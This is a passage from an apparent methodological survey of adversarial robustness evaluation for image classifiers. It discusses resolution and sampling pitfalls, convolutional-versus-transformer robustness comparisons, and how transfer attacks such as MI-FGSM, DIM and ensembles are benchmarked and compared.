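| Pixels a side | Clean | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

A larger image helps the network classify, but it also gives the attacker more values to change, which matters more as ε grows. Papers should therefore state the input size.

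Researchers should also state whether the budget applies before or after resizing, particularly for ℓ2 budgets. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 224 × 224 by repeating its pixels multiplies the ℓ2 norm of any perturbation by seven. A budget of 0.5 on the enlarged image therefore allows only a seventh of the change per value that it would allow on the original.

### Errors in choosing the images

A test on part of a dataset should use a random sample, so that its result differs from the full dataset's only by sampling error. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are often stored in order of class, with 50 per class, so the first 1,000 may cover only 20 of the 1,000 classes.

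When a tester keeps only the images that each model classifies correctly, the test sets can differ between models, and a less accurate model may be left with easier images. Durgule recorded attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images for each network, and the networks' clean accuracies ranged from 84% to 92%. A tester can compare attacks on several models by using the images that all of them classify correctly, but needs the full sample to measure robust accuracy.

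Unequal class sizes can also distort an average. In Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' set of generated images, two of the ten generators produced 49% of the images, so they largely determine the overall result. Reporting accuracy for each class avoids this.

Results on MNIST alone are poor evidence for a general claim. Most of its pixels are nearly black or white, so a network can remove much of a perturbation by rounding pixel values, which doesn't work on ordinary photographs. Attacks also rank differently on MNIST, as Square's strong results there showed. Fashion-MNIST has more grey pixels, but its images are still small, and Durgule's conclusions about attack trajectories come from that dataset and one small architecture.

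### What a second dataset adds

Testing on a second dataset shows whether a method's advantage carries over. On ImageNet at 8/255, ConvNeXt-B was 4.5 points more robust than the transformer XCiT-L. After fine-tuning, its lead shrank to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, and it trailed by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100. The two models differed in training method as well as architecture.

The second dataset should differ from the first in whatever might explain the result. After CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is a reasonable check on whether a method copes with more classes and fewer images per class. But the images in both datasets are the same size, so CIFAR-100 can't show whether the method works at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network on food photographs at every resolution, while on generated pictures three different architectures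 were the most robust at different resolutions.

Testing on a second dataset doesn't make up for a weak attack. If a defence masks its gradients, PGD can fail on both datasets, and the agreement between them makes a false result look more convincing. The tester has to check the attack separately on each dataset.

Averaging robust accuracies across datasets is also unhelpful, because the result depends on the budget chosen for each dataset. For ConvNeXt-B, the average over CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is 57% with the usual budgets and 46% with a budget of 8/255 for both.

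## What changes when the architecture changes

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists the results of 17 RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, a convolutional ConvNeXt with 28.6 million parameters has a robust accuracy of 50.1%, while Swin-B, a transformer with 87.8 million parameters, has 38.8%. Different researchers trained the two models in different ways, so the 11.3-point gap may have little to do with architecture.

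We can attribute a gap in robustness between two networks to their architectures only if the gap remains when everything else is equal, including network size, training data, any pretraining (earlier training on another dataset) and the training recipe. The recipe covers the optimiser, the number of epochs and the augmentation (random changes to the training images).

A convolutional network, such as ResNet, WideResNet or ConvNeXt, slides small filters over the image, so each value in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Later layers combine these local features over larger areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each patch with a weighted mix of other patches, using weights that the network computes from the image.

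### The transformer dispute

In 2021, two groups reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these comparisons were unfair. The comparisons typically paired ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million, and the models often also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation.

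Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs without extra data, and clean accuracy was almost equal (76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S). Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. But that budget is a quarter of one brightness step, and at the usual 4/255 both networks had a robust accuracy of 0%.

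They then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255. This was harder to do fairly because the two networks normally train differently. ResNets use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and little augmentation, while DeiT-S uses AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, and strong augmentation that distorts and mixes images. Adversarial training failed on DeiT-S with full augmentation from the start, but worked when the augmentation grew stronger over the first ten epochs. ResNet-50 failed to train with AdamW and was unstable with strong augmentation.

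The table gives robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. GELU is an activation function like ReLU, but it is smooth at zero, where ReLU has a sharp corner.

| Network | SGD, no strong augmentation | AdamW, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.3% | Failed or unstable |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.3% | – |
| DeiT-S, which uses GELU | 31.9% | 40.3% |

With its usual ReLU, ResNet-50 was eight points behind DeiT-S. Changing only the activation function closed the gap, and the two networks were also level under AutoAttack, with ResNet-50 at 35.51% and DeiT-S at 35.50%. The change probably helped because adversarial training uses gradients to find its examples, and the gradient of ReLU jumps at zero.

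GELU is an activation function, so it is part of the network, although Bai and colleagues describe it as part of the transformer's training recipe. Their result is therefore better evidence about which part of the architecture matters. A smooth activation function made a large difference to robust accuracy, and attention was not necessary for the higher accuracy.

The two networks that tied used different optimisers and augmentation, so the comparison was also not fully matched. With the same SGD recipe, ResNet-50 with GELU was 8.4 points ahead of DeiT-S, but that comparison isn't fair either, because the recipe was designed for ResNets.

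Augmentation explained an even larger gap under a patch attack, which covers up to 10% of the image with four textured patches. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Bai and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, and its accuracy rose to 49.1%. Adding a second kind of augmentation raised it to 52.4%.

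### An advantage that remained on shifted data

The transformer did keep an advantage on images that differ from the training data but were not altered by an attacker. Bai and colleagues tried several optimisers, learning-rate schedules and kinds of augmentation for ResNet-50, and the last column shows the best combination.

| Test | DeiT-S | ResNet-50, usual recipe | ResNet-50, best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
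| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs), accuracy | 12.2% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures), accuracy | 13.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and similar), error score | 48.0 | 57.9 | 52.3 |

The ImageNet-A result is less convincing than the other two. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *EasyRobust* that the dataset consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so it is biased against this architecture.

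Training one network to imitate the other did not remove the difference. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S had an error score of 54.2 on ImageNet-C, while a DeiT-S that learned from ResNet-50 had 49.3. This suggests that the architecture itself contributes to DeiT-S's advantage.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) similarly found that transformers were generally more robust to changes such as blur and compression than ResNets of similar size with the same pretraining. Pretraining also mattered, but its effect depended on the perturbation. Of two transformers with the same architecture and size, DINOv2 was more stable under JPEG compression and CLIP was more stable under defocus blur.

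These results concern changes made without an attacker, so they do not support a claim about adversarial robustness.

### Adversarially trained transformers since 2021

Mao and colleagues adversarially trained many ImageNet networks at 4/255, and the five with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack were all transformers. Swin-B led with 47.42%. The transformer ViT-S/16 reached 39.20%, compared with 34.9% for ResNet-50, which is similar in size.

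However, the convolutional networks were trained for 90 epochs with SGD and simple augmentation, while the transformers were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. Bai and colleagues' transformer, also in the results, has the same architecture as ViT-S/16 but a different training recipe, and its robust accuracy was 35.50%. The recipe therefore changed robust accuracy by 3.7 points within one architecture, almost as much as the 4.3-point gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet-50.

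Wu and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison on CIFAR-10 by training a transformer, ViT-B/2, on the same 50 million synthetic images and for the same 2,000 epochs as an earlier WideResNet-70-16. Under AutoAttack, the transformer's accuracy was 71.31% and the WideResNet's was 70.69%. The 0.62-point difference is smaller than the sampling error of either figure, about 0.9 points. However, the transformer has 85 million parameters, compared with the WideResNet's 267 million, and uses a little over half the computation per image.

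Their best result, 74.97%, came from a transformer with 302 million parameters trained for 10,000 epochs. It scored 3.66 points higher than the smaller transformer because of its size and longer training. The synthetic images had a bigger effect. In a shorter experiment, ViT-B/2 had a robust accuracy of 56.85% under PGD when it trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% when 90% of its training images were synthetic.

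The choice of optimiser could have changed the conclusion. The transformer reached 75.06% clean accuracy with SGD and 94.35% with Lion, a newer optimiser. A smaller WideResNet did about equally well with both. Using SGD for both architectures would have made the recipes identical but left the transformer badly trained.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) deals with this problem by tuning the settings separately for each model. It covers 40 pretrained networks in three size bands, adversarially fine-tuned on six small datasets. The score combines clean accuracy, accuracy on ordinary corruptions, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack in three norms. ConvNeXt-B scored highest overall, and the best network on each dataset was convolutional.

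This is good evidence that transformers have no general advantage, but weaker evidence that convolution is better. ConvNeXt-B was the only convolutional architecture in the largest size band, and its designers had borrowed many details from transformers, including GELU. The ranking also depended on the training method. Convolutional networks gained from TRADES, while attention-based networks did about equally well with TRADES and standard adversarial training. Using only standard adversarial training would have made the convolutional networks look worse by comparison.

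### One architecture with three recipes

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports results for three Swin-B models, including the one with 38.8%. The table shows some of the paper's results. A "conv stem" is a short series of convolutional layers that replaces the usual first layer.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
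| Swin-B, first recipe (2022) | 87.8 | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B, second recipe (2024) | 87.8 | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| Swin-B, third recipe (2024) | 87.8 | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-S with conv stem | 22.8 | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T with conv stem | 28.6 | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| ViT-B with conv stem | 87.1 | 57.9% | 56.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B with conv stem | 88.8 | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| XCiT-S12, a transformer | 26.3 | 46.0% | 43.1% |
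| WideResNet-50-2 (2024) | 68.9 | 48.4% | 42.4% |

The three Swin-B models differ by up to 18.9 points, more than the gap between the first Swin-B and ConvNeXt-T. Between those two models, ConvNeXt-T is the better choice because it is smaller and clearly more robust on these images. But the comparison doesn't show that convolution is better, because the best Swin-B is 7.6 points ahead of ConvNeXt-T.

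The four models with a conv stem are a better comparison, because the same researchers trained them for *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S by 0.6 points, and ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by 2.5. But among the four main models in the 2026 paper, the transformer Swin-L (62.3%) is 2.2 points ahead of ConvNeXt-L (60.1%). Those two models are almost the same size and had similar training. All these differences are too small to be convincing with 1,000 test images and one trained copy of each model. The 2026 paper makes no causal claim about architecture.

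### Size and training data

Within a family of models that share a recipe, larger networks are usually more robust. In the same set of results, the robust accuracy of the three XCiT transformers rises from 43.1% at 26 million parameters to 47.0% at 46 million and 49.6% at 104 million. ConvNeXt with a conv stem rises from 50.1% at 29 million to 60.5% at 198 million. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also finds that larger networks do better after full fine-tuning.

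*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports no correlation between parameter count and robustness, but it compares different architectures and measures how much each model relies on robust features. Size can still help within each family even if differences between families hide the effect, as they would if someone plotted the three Swin-B models with the other models.

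The effects of size and data are also hard to separate. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks covered images with geometric patterns, added noise and other corruptions, or used artistic versions of the objects, without using gradients or limiting the size of the change. Among images that a model classified correctly before the attack, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

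Zimmerli and colleagues point out that the first figure is not adjusted for size, although models with more training data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59). Suppose that models with ten times the data were on average 1.7 times as large. Going by the 13.4-point figure, their size alone would lower the success rate by 13.4 × log₁₀(1.7), or about 3.1 points. That would explain nearly all of the apparent benefit of more data. Likewise, the figure for size is not adjusted for the amount of training data.

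A comparison of architectures can mislead in the same way. If the transformers in a study are larger than the other models or were trained on more images, their average robustness includes the benefit of those differences.

Model names can be misleading about size. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* places DeiT-Tiny among networks with 5 to 10 million parameters and Swin-Tiny among those with 25 to 30 million.

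### The same attack can be weaker on one architecture

An attack with fixed settings may estimate one network's robust accuracy well but miss many adversarial examples on another, because the best step size and loss depend on the network's gradients and logits. Researchers who tune an attack on ResNets can therefore overestimate the robustness of a transformer, and the same can happen when they tune on transformers and test a ResNet.

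Across the 17 ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, AutoAttack lowered accuracy 1.1 to 6.0 points further than PGD with 100 steps did. All these gaps are larger than the typical 1% that Doldo and colleagues reported for ImageNet. ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S by 3.3 points under PGD, but most of that lead disappears under AutoAttack. WideResNet-50-2 leads XCiT-S12 by 2.4 points under PGD but trails it by 0.7 under AutoAttack.

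Such reversals are uncommon in this set, where the two attacks rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.994). Network type alone doesn't explain the gap, since ConvNeXt-T has one of the largest gaps and ConvNeXt-L the smallest. PGD is good enough to separate models ten points apart, but not two.

If an attack is very weak, the ranking of networks may reflect little except how badly the attack works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) tests a newer type of network that reads image patches in sequence and keeps a running summary of them. It compares one such model, VMamba, with other undefended ImageNet networks under FGSM at 8/255.

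| Version | VMamba | Swin | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 42.9% | 28.9% | 36.4% | 2.3% |
| Small | 48.4% | 48.0% | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Base | 51.2% | 54.8% | 51.3% | 24.2% |

Under FGSM, VMamba's accuracy is 14 points higher than Swin's in the tiny version and 3.5 points lower in the base version. But 20 steps of PGD at the same budget reduced every model's accuracy almost to zero. The large differences in the table therefore show how often FGSM's single step fails on each network, not how robust the networks are. ViT looks the weakest because FGSM works best on it.

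*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports a different result for the base versions, with VMamba ahead of Swin by 4.1 points under FGSM and 12.2 points under PGD. To lead by 12.2 points, VMamba must have kept at least 12.2% accuracy, so this PGD attack must have had a smaller budget or been weaker than the one Malik and colleagues used. Neither study shows that undefended state space models are robust at 8/255.

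Some attacks are also designed in ways that make them more effective against one architecture than another. Malik and colleagues found that ViT models were the most resistant when the attack could change only fine detail, but state space models did better when it could change the whole image. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes an attack that treats the image as a sum of waves and shifts their positions. This attack reduced the accuracy of transformers more than that of ResNets. Square starts with a pattern of stripes that works well against convolutional networks, so the attack may need more queries on a transformer. A test that uses only one of these attacks can favour one architecture over another.

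### Separating the causes

The most direct way to isolate a cause is to change one part of a network and train it again. Bai and colleagues did this with GELU. In Mao and colleagues' results, adding a block that adjusts the strength of each internal channel raised ResNet-101's clean accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 3.9 under the same training recipe. Such experiments identify specific changes a designer can make, but they don't settle whether transformers as a whole are more robust.

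A comparison of two whole architectures needs more controls:

1. Match the number of parameters and the computation per image, and repeat the comparison at two or more sizes.
2. Use the same training images, including synthetic ones, and the same pretraining.
3. Train each architecture with both recipes, then tune each one separately with the same amount of computation. Choose the settings on validation images, not on the test set.
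4. Train several copies of each network from different random seeds.
5. Include both standard and adversarial training, and report robust accuracy at several budgets.
6. Run the same checks on the attack for every model. If one network needs a different loss or more steps, try the change on the others as well.

In the third step, using a shared recipe shows what happens when only the architecture changes, but the recipe may suit one network much better than another. Tuning each architecture separately compares them near their best. If the same architecture does better in both comparisons, the choice of recipe is unlikely to be the reason.

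When the difference between two architectures is small, each must be trained with several random seeds. Suppose that robust accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With three runs of each architecture, the 95% interval for the difference between their averages is about ±1.1 points. With five runs it is about ±0.7, which is still too wide to establish a lead as small as the 0.62 points in the CIFAR-10 comparison of Wu and colleagues.

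Standard and adversarial training need separate results because an architecture may behave differently under each. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed a small transformer whose input has one informative patch among several patches of noise. With small perturbations, attention learns to give the informative patch more weight. Moderate perturbations cancel this learning, so every patch keeps nearly the same weight and the network behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but the proof then requires more training images or a stronger signal. Real transformers are far more complex and may not behave this way, but the result shows that adversarial training can weaken a mechanism that distinguishes one architecture from another, in this case attention.

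The comparison should also cover more than one dataset. After adversarial fine-tuning, Malik and colleagues found that the tiny VMamba was more robust than the tiny ViT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with large images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the ViT models did better.

Even with only two architectures, two sizes, two recipes, two kinds of training and five seeds, the full design requires 80 training runs per dataset. For pretrained networks, a test that uses less compute can narrow the choice of models first. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared two such tests: training only the final layer for 50 epochs, and training the whole network for five. The first better predicted which models would do well after 50 epochs of full training, especially with TRADES.

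## Attacks made on one model and tested on another

An adversarial example made on one model often fools others, even models with a different architecture. Researchers call this transfer. The attacker uses the gradients of a surrogate model to make the example, then tries it on a target model without querying the target beforehand. A transfer test therefore measures the threat from an attacker who has no access to the target. It can also expose gradient masking, as it did for the reinforcement-learning network in the section on weak attacks.

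The results usually form a table with one row per surrogate and one column per target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has such a table of attack success rates for four adversarially trained ImageNet models. The attack was ten steps of PGD at 4/255, run on 500 images.

| Surrogate | Target: ResNet-50 | Target: ConvNeXt-B | Target: ViT-B | Target: Swin-B |
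|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

The figures on the diagonal are white-box results, because the surrogate and target are the same model, and the rest are transfer results. A row shows how useful a model is as a surrogate, and a column shows how vulnerable it is as a target. The two can differ, as examples made on ConvNeXt-B fooled ResNet-50 on 6.8% of the images, but examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt-B on only 1.4%.

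Some studies measure transfer using only the examples that fooled the surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) calculates a "transfer rate" from those examples and, separately, an error rate over all examples. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) also requires the surrogate to have classified the original image correctly. Suppose an attack fools the surrogate on 400 of 1,000 images, and 300 of those 400 examples also fool the target, while none of the other 600 do. The transfer rate is 75%, but the success rate over all images is 30%. The transfer rate is more relevant to an attacker who can discard the examples that fail on the surrogate before attacking the target.

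### Keeping a perturbation from fitting only its surrogate

In the section on attacks, FGSM fooled a small linear classifier with the weights (2, −1, 0.5) by changing its input by (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25). Suppose a target model has the weights (2, −0.5, −1) and gives the original input the same score, 0.7. The same perturbation lowers the target's score only to 0.325, so the answer is still "cat". The changes to x₁ and x₂ lower both models' scores, but the change to x₃ raises the target's.

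*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares poor transfer to overfitting. Making the perturbation on the surrogate is like training a model, and trying it on the target is like testing that model on new data. Many transfer attacks are therefore ways to stop the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely.

One way is momentum. MI-FGSM takes small steps as PGD does, but each step follows a running sum of gradients:

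g_{k+1} = μ · g_k + ∇ₓloss(x_k, y) / ‖∇ₓloss(x_k, y)‖₁,

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α · sign(g_{k+1}) ).

The factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. Suppose the scaled gradient for one colour value is 3, −1, 3 and −1 over four steps. Without momentum, the value goes up, down, up and down, and ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running sum is 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the value goes up at every step. Brief reversals, which may be specific to the surrogate, no longer affect the result.

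Another way to improve transfer is to transform the image before computing the gradient. The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. Other attacks average the gradients of several copies of the image, which they may shift, rescale, or cut into blocks and shuffle. A perturbation that works only at exact pixel positions will do poorly on the transformed images.

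The attacker can also attack an ensemble of surrogates by averaging their probabilities, logits or losses. In the small example, adding a second surrogate with weights (2, −1, −1) makes the average weights (2, −1, −0.25), so FGSM on the average score changes the input by (−0.25, +0.25, +0.25). This lowers the target's score to −0.175 and changes its answer to "dog", but the original surrogate's score falls only to 0.075, so its answer stays "cat".

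### The benchmark of February 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues collected more than 100 transfer attacks and ran them under common settings. Most attacks used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The targets were ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The table shows success rates for some of the untargeted attacks. I-FGSM is PGD without a random start. MEF looks for regions where the loss stays high in every direction, and OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations.

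| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of how well it transfers. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on twice as many images as FGSM did, but FGSM transferred better to all 12 other models. The last five attacks in the table have almost equal success rates on the surrogate, but range from 7.5% to 90.6% on ViT.

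Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting. The size of the perturbation may also contribute. FGSM changes nearly every colour value by the full 16/255, whereas I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6/255 and reaches the full budget only where the gradient never changes sign. Momentum makes sign changes rarer, so it probably produces perturbations that are larger as well as less specific to the attacked model. Reporting the average perturbation size would help to separate the two effects.

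The benchmark's averages partly hide differences in transfer because they include the surrogate. FGSM averaged 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%, but without the surrogate, ResNet-50, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. The problem is worse for ensembles. A basic ensemble attack with four convolutional surrogates averaged 66.8%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, but four of the 13 models in that average were the ensemble's own surrogates. On the nine models that neither attack used, the ensemble still had a large advantage, averaging 52.2% compared with 27.7%.

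Several newer attacks transferred less well than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each gradient using the gradients at nearby points, averaged 52.7%, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame earlier papers for comparing new attacks with weak baselines.

Ensemble attacks may also work less well in settings harder than those they were developed for. In *TransferBench*, Brau and colleagues (2025) tested them in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some with robust targets. Existing methods did not carry over to the harder settings, and refining the examples by querying the target helped little or not at all.

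### Four sources of unfair comparisons

Wang, Ge and colleagues list four practices that can distort a comparison of transfer attacks.

The first problem is comparing attacks from different categories. Many of these attacks can be combined, and the benchmark runs DIM and similar attacks on top of MI-FGSM. If a paper adds a new image transformation to momentum and compares the result with momentum alone, it shows that transformations help, but not that the new one is better than an existing one such as DIM. Someone who only wants the strongest attack can still compare across categories.

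Old model weights are another source of error. The torchvision library has replaced its original ResNet weights with more robust ones, trained with stronger augmentation, so two papers that report attacks on "ResNet-50" may have used different weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend the new weights.

A real attacker usually has to send an image file, so the tester should save each image, load it again and then run the target model on it. Many researchers skip this step and test the images in floating-point form. Saving as PNG rounds every colour value to a whole brightness step, which changes it by up to half a step. Half a step is about 3% of a 16/255 budget but 12.5% of a 4/255 budget. JPEG discards fine detail as well, so a JPEG test also measures whether the perturbation survives compression. After loading the file, the tester should check again that the perturbation is within the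 budget.

Papers often don't report how much computation an attack needs. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used an attack called MIG, which builds each step from gradients at 20 brightness levels of the image. It took about seven times as long as 20-step PGD. The benchmark's tables also omit this information. The benchmark fixes the number of steps for most attacks but not the number of gradients, and OPS averages over many copies at each step, so some of its lead may come from extra computation.

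### Clean errors that look like successful attacks

One of the benchmark's five defences is an adversarially trained model from 2020. Most untargeted attacks succeeded against it between 38% and 46% of the time, even those whose success rates differed widely on other models. I-FGSM succeeded 39.7% of the time, but only 5.9% of the time against a defence that removes noise from the image before classification. Judging by those two figures, adversarial training looks much weaker than noise removal.

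The likely explanation is that the adversarially trained model misclassifies almost 40% of the images without any attack. The benchmark's success rate counts every wrong answer on an altered image, even if the model also got the original wrong. Wang, Ge and colleagues don't give the model's accuracy on unaltered images, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but their targeted results support the explanation. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the attacker's chosen class, which rarely happens when the model is wrong without an attack. Nearly all the targeted attacks scored 0.3% or less on this model. Everywhere Attack, for example, scored 64.2% on VGG-16 and 0.2% on the adversarially trained model.

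If the clean error is about 39%, I-FGSM added less than one percentage point to it. OPS produced an error of 60.9%, which would be about 22 points above the clean error and would mean that it fooled the model on about 36% of the images the model had classified correctly. OPS also fooled the noise-removing defence on 98.1% of the images, so adversarial training is clearly the better of the two defences under a strong attack.

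Also reporting the error without an attack avoids this problem. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) does so for 17 defended ImageNet models. These models misclassified 28.3% of the images before any attack and 30.0% under transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates, so the attacks added only 1.7 percentage points.

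### Image damage or a shared weakness?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues raise two further objections to the usual way of measuring transfer. An untargeted perturbation of 16/255 may simply damage the image, which would make many models fail even if they share no particular weakness. Researchers also tend to credit transfer to similar architectures, when similar training may be the real cause. To deal with these problems, they propose four controls:

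- Use a smaller untargeted budget, 4/255, for the main test.
- Run a targeted attack at 16/255, since general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer.
- Test transfer between an ordinary and a robust model of the same architecture.
- Use only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

The table shows the average success rates of four attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on ordinary ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B models. BFA attacks the surrogate's internal features.

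| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

Success rates are far lower under the stricter tests, but this doesn't prove that the larger perturbations worked only by damaging the images. Every attack gets weaker with a smaller budget, including those that exploit a real weakness the models share. With the same 16/255 budget as the other attacks, PGD fooled the targets on only 6.2% of the images, so changes of that size do not automatically cause errors.

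Wang, Zheng and colleagues also ran PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B at 16/255. The resulting examples fooled ordinary models on 78.5% of the images, and the researchers offer this as further evidence that the usual test overstates transfer. The result shows that transfer depends heavily on the surrogate, but they ran no control with random noise, so it's unclear whether image damage was the cause. A direct check would be to add the perturbation made for one image to a different image. If accuracy fell almost as far, the damage would be general rather than specific to the original image.

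When a targeted attack transfers poorly, the attack itself may be weak. Targeted attacks have long transferred much less often than untargeted ones, which is why many studies report only untargeted results, as *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one entry with a budget of 16/255 had untargeted success rates near or above 90% on many ordinary networks, but its targeted version "does not transfer well". Wang, Zheng and colleagues gave their targeted attacks only ten steps, and several did badly even on the surrogate, where BFA succeeded on 27.0% of the images. Wang, Ge and colleagues used 300 steps, and an attack that learns which image transformations to combine succeeded on 80.5% of the images for VGG-16, 84.3% for Swin and 41.5% for ViT.

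### Architecture and training

The same-architecture test gives clearer results and shows that sharing an architecture is not enough for strong transfer. At 4/255, examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% to 2.2% of the images, depending on the attack. Examples made on the robust model fooled the ordinary one on 1.4% to 6.4%.

Architecture can still matter when the two models had similar training. Awad and colleagues tested a large transformer, ViT-B/16, with examples made on four smaller models. When all the models had ordinary training, ViT-B/16's accuracy was 33.9% on examples from a small transformer and 43.9% to 60.4% on examples from three convolutional networks. When all had adversarial training, its accuracy was 6.9% and 16.8% to 21.5%, respectively.

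A robust target resists white-box attacks too, so a low transfer rate doesn't necessarily mean that it shares few weaknesses with the surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore divide by the success rate of the same attack when made on the target itself:

normalised success rate = transfer success rate / white-box success rate on the target.

In the table at the start of this section, examples made on Swin-B fooled ViT-B on 13.6% of the images, and a direct attack on ViT-B succeeded on 42.0%, so the normalised rate is 13.6/42.0, or 32%. Across all 12 pairs of different robust models, the normalised rate ranges from 10% to 32% and averages 18%. It is only 0.4/32.2, or about 1%, for examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on the robust one. Robust models therefore seem to share weaknesses with one another that they don't share with ordinary models.

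The normalised rate can also be higher because the white-box attack is weaker. For examples made on ConvNeXt-B and tested on ResNet-50, the normalised rate is 21% with PGD and 66% with OPS. The transfer rates are close, at 6.8% and 8.8%, but when the examples were made on ResNet-50, PGD succeeded on 32.2% of the images and OPS on only 13.4%. Dividing each transfer rate by the success rate of the strongest known white-box attack would make the normalised rates comparable between attacks.

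In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests on adversarially trained classifiers, PGD at 4/255 transferred between different models on an average of 5.8% of the images, and OPS on 5.9%. At 16/255, the averages rose to 37.2% and 48.5%. The rates at 4/255 are too low to support their argument that breaching one defence can expose its whole family.

Their evidence is stronger for purifiers, which try to remove the perturbation before an ordinary classifier sees the image. They made examples on a simple diffusion-based purifier and tested them on eight others at 4/255, with success rates from 58.0% to 96.2%. The rate was 63.6% on DiffPure, a well-known diffusion-based defence. It fell to 7.4% when the examples were made on a model with a simple averaging filter instead, and to 6.0% when that model had no purifier.

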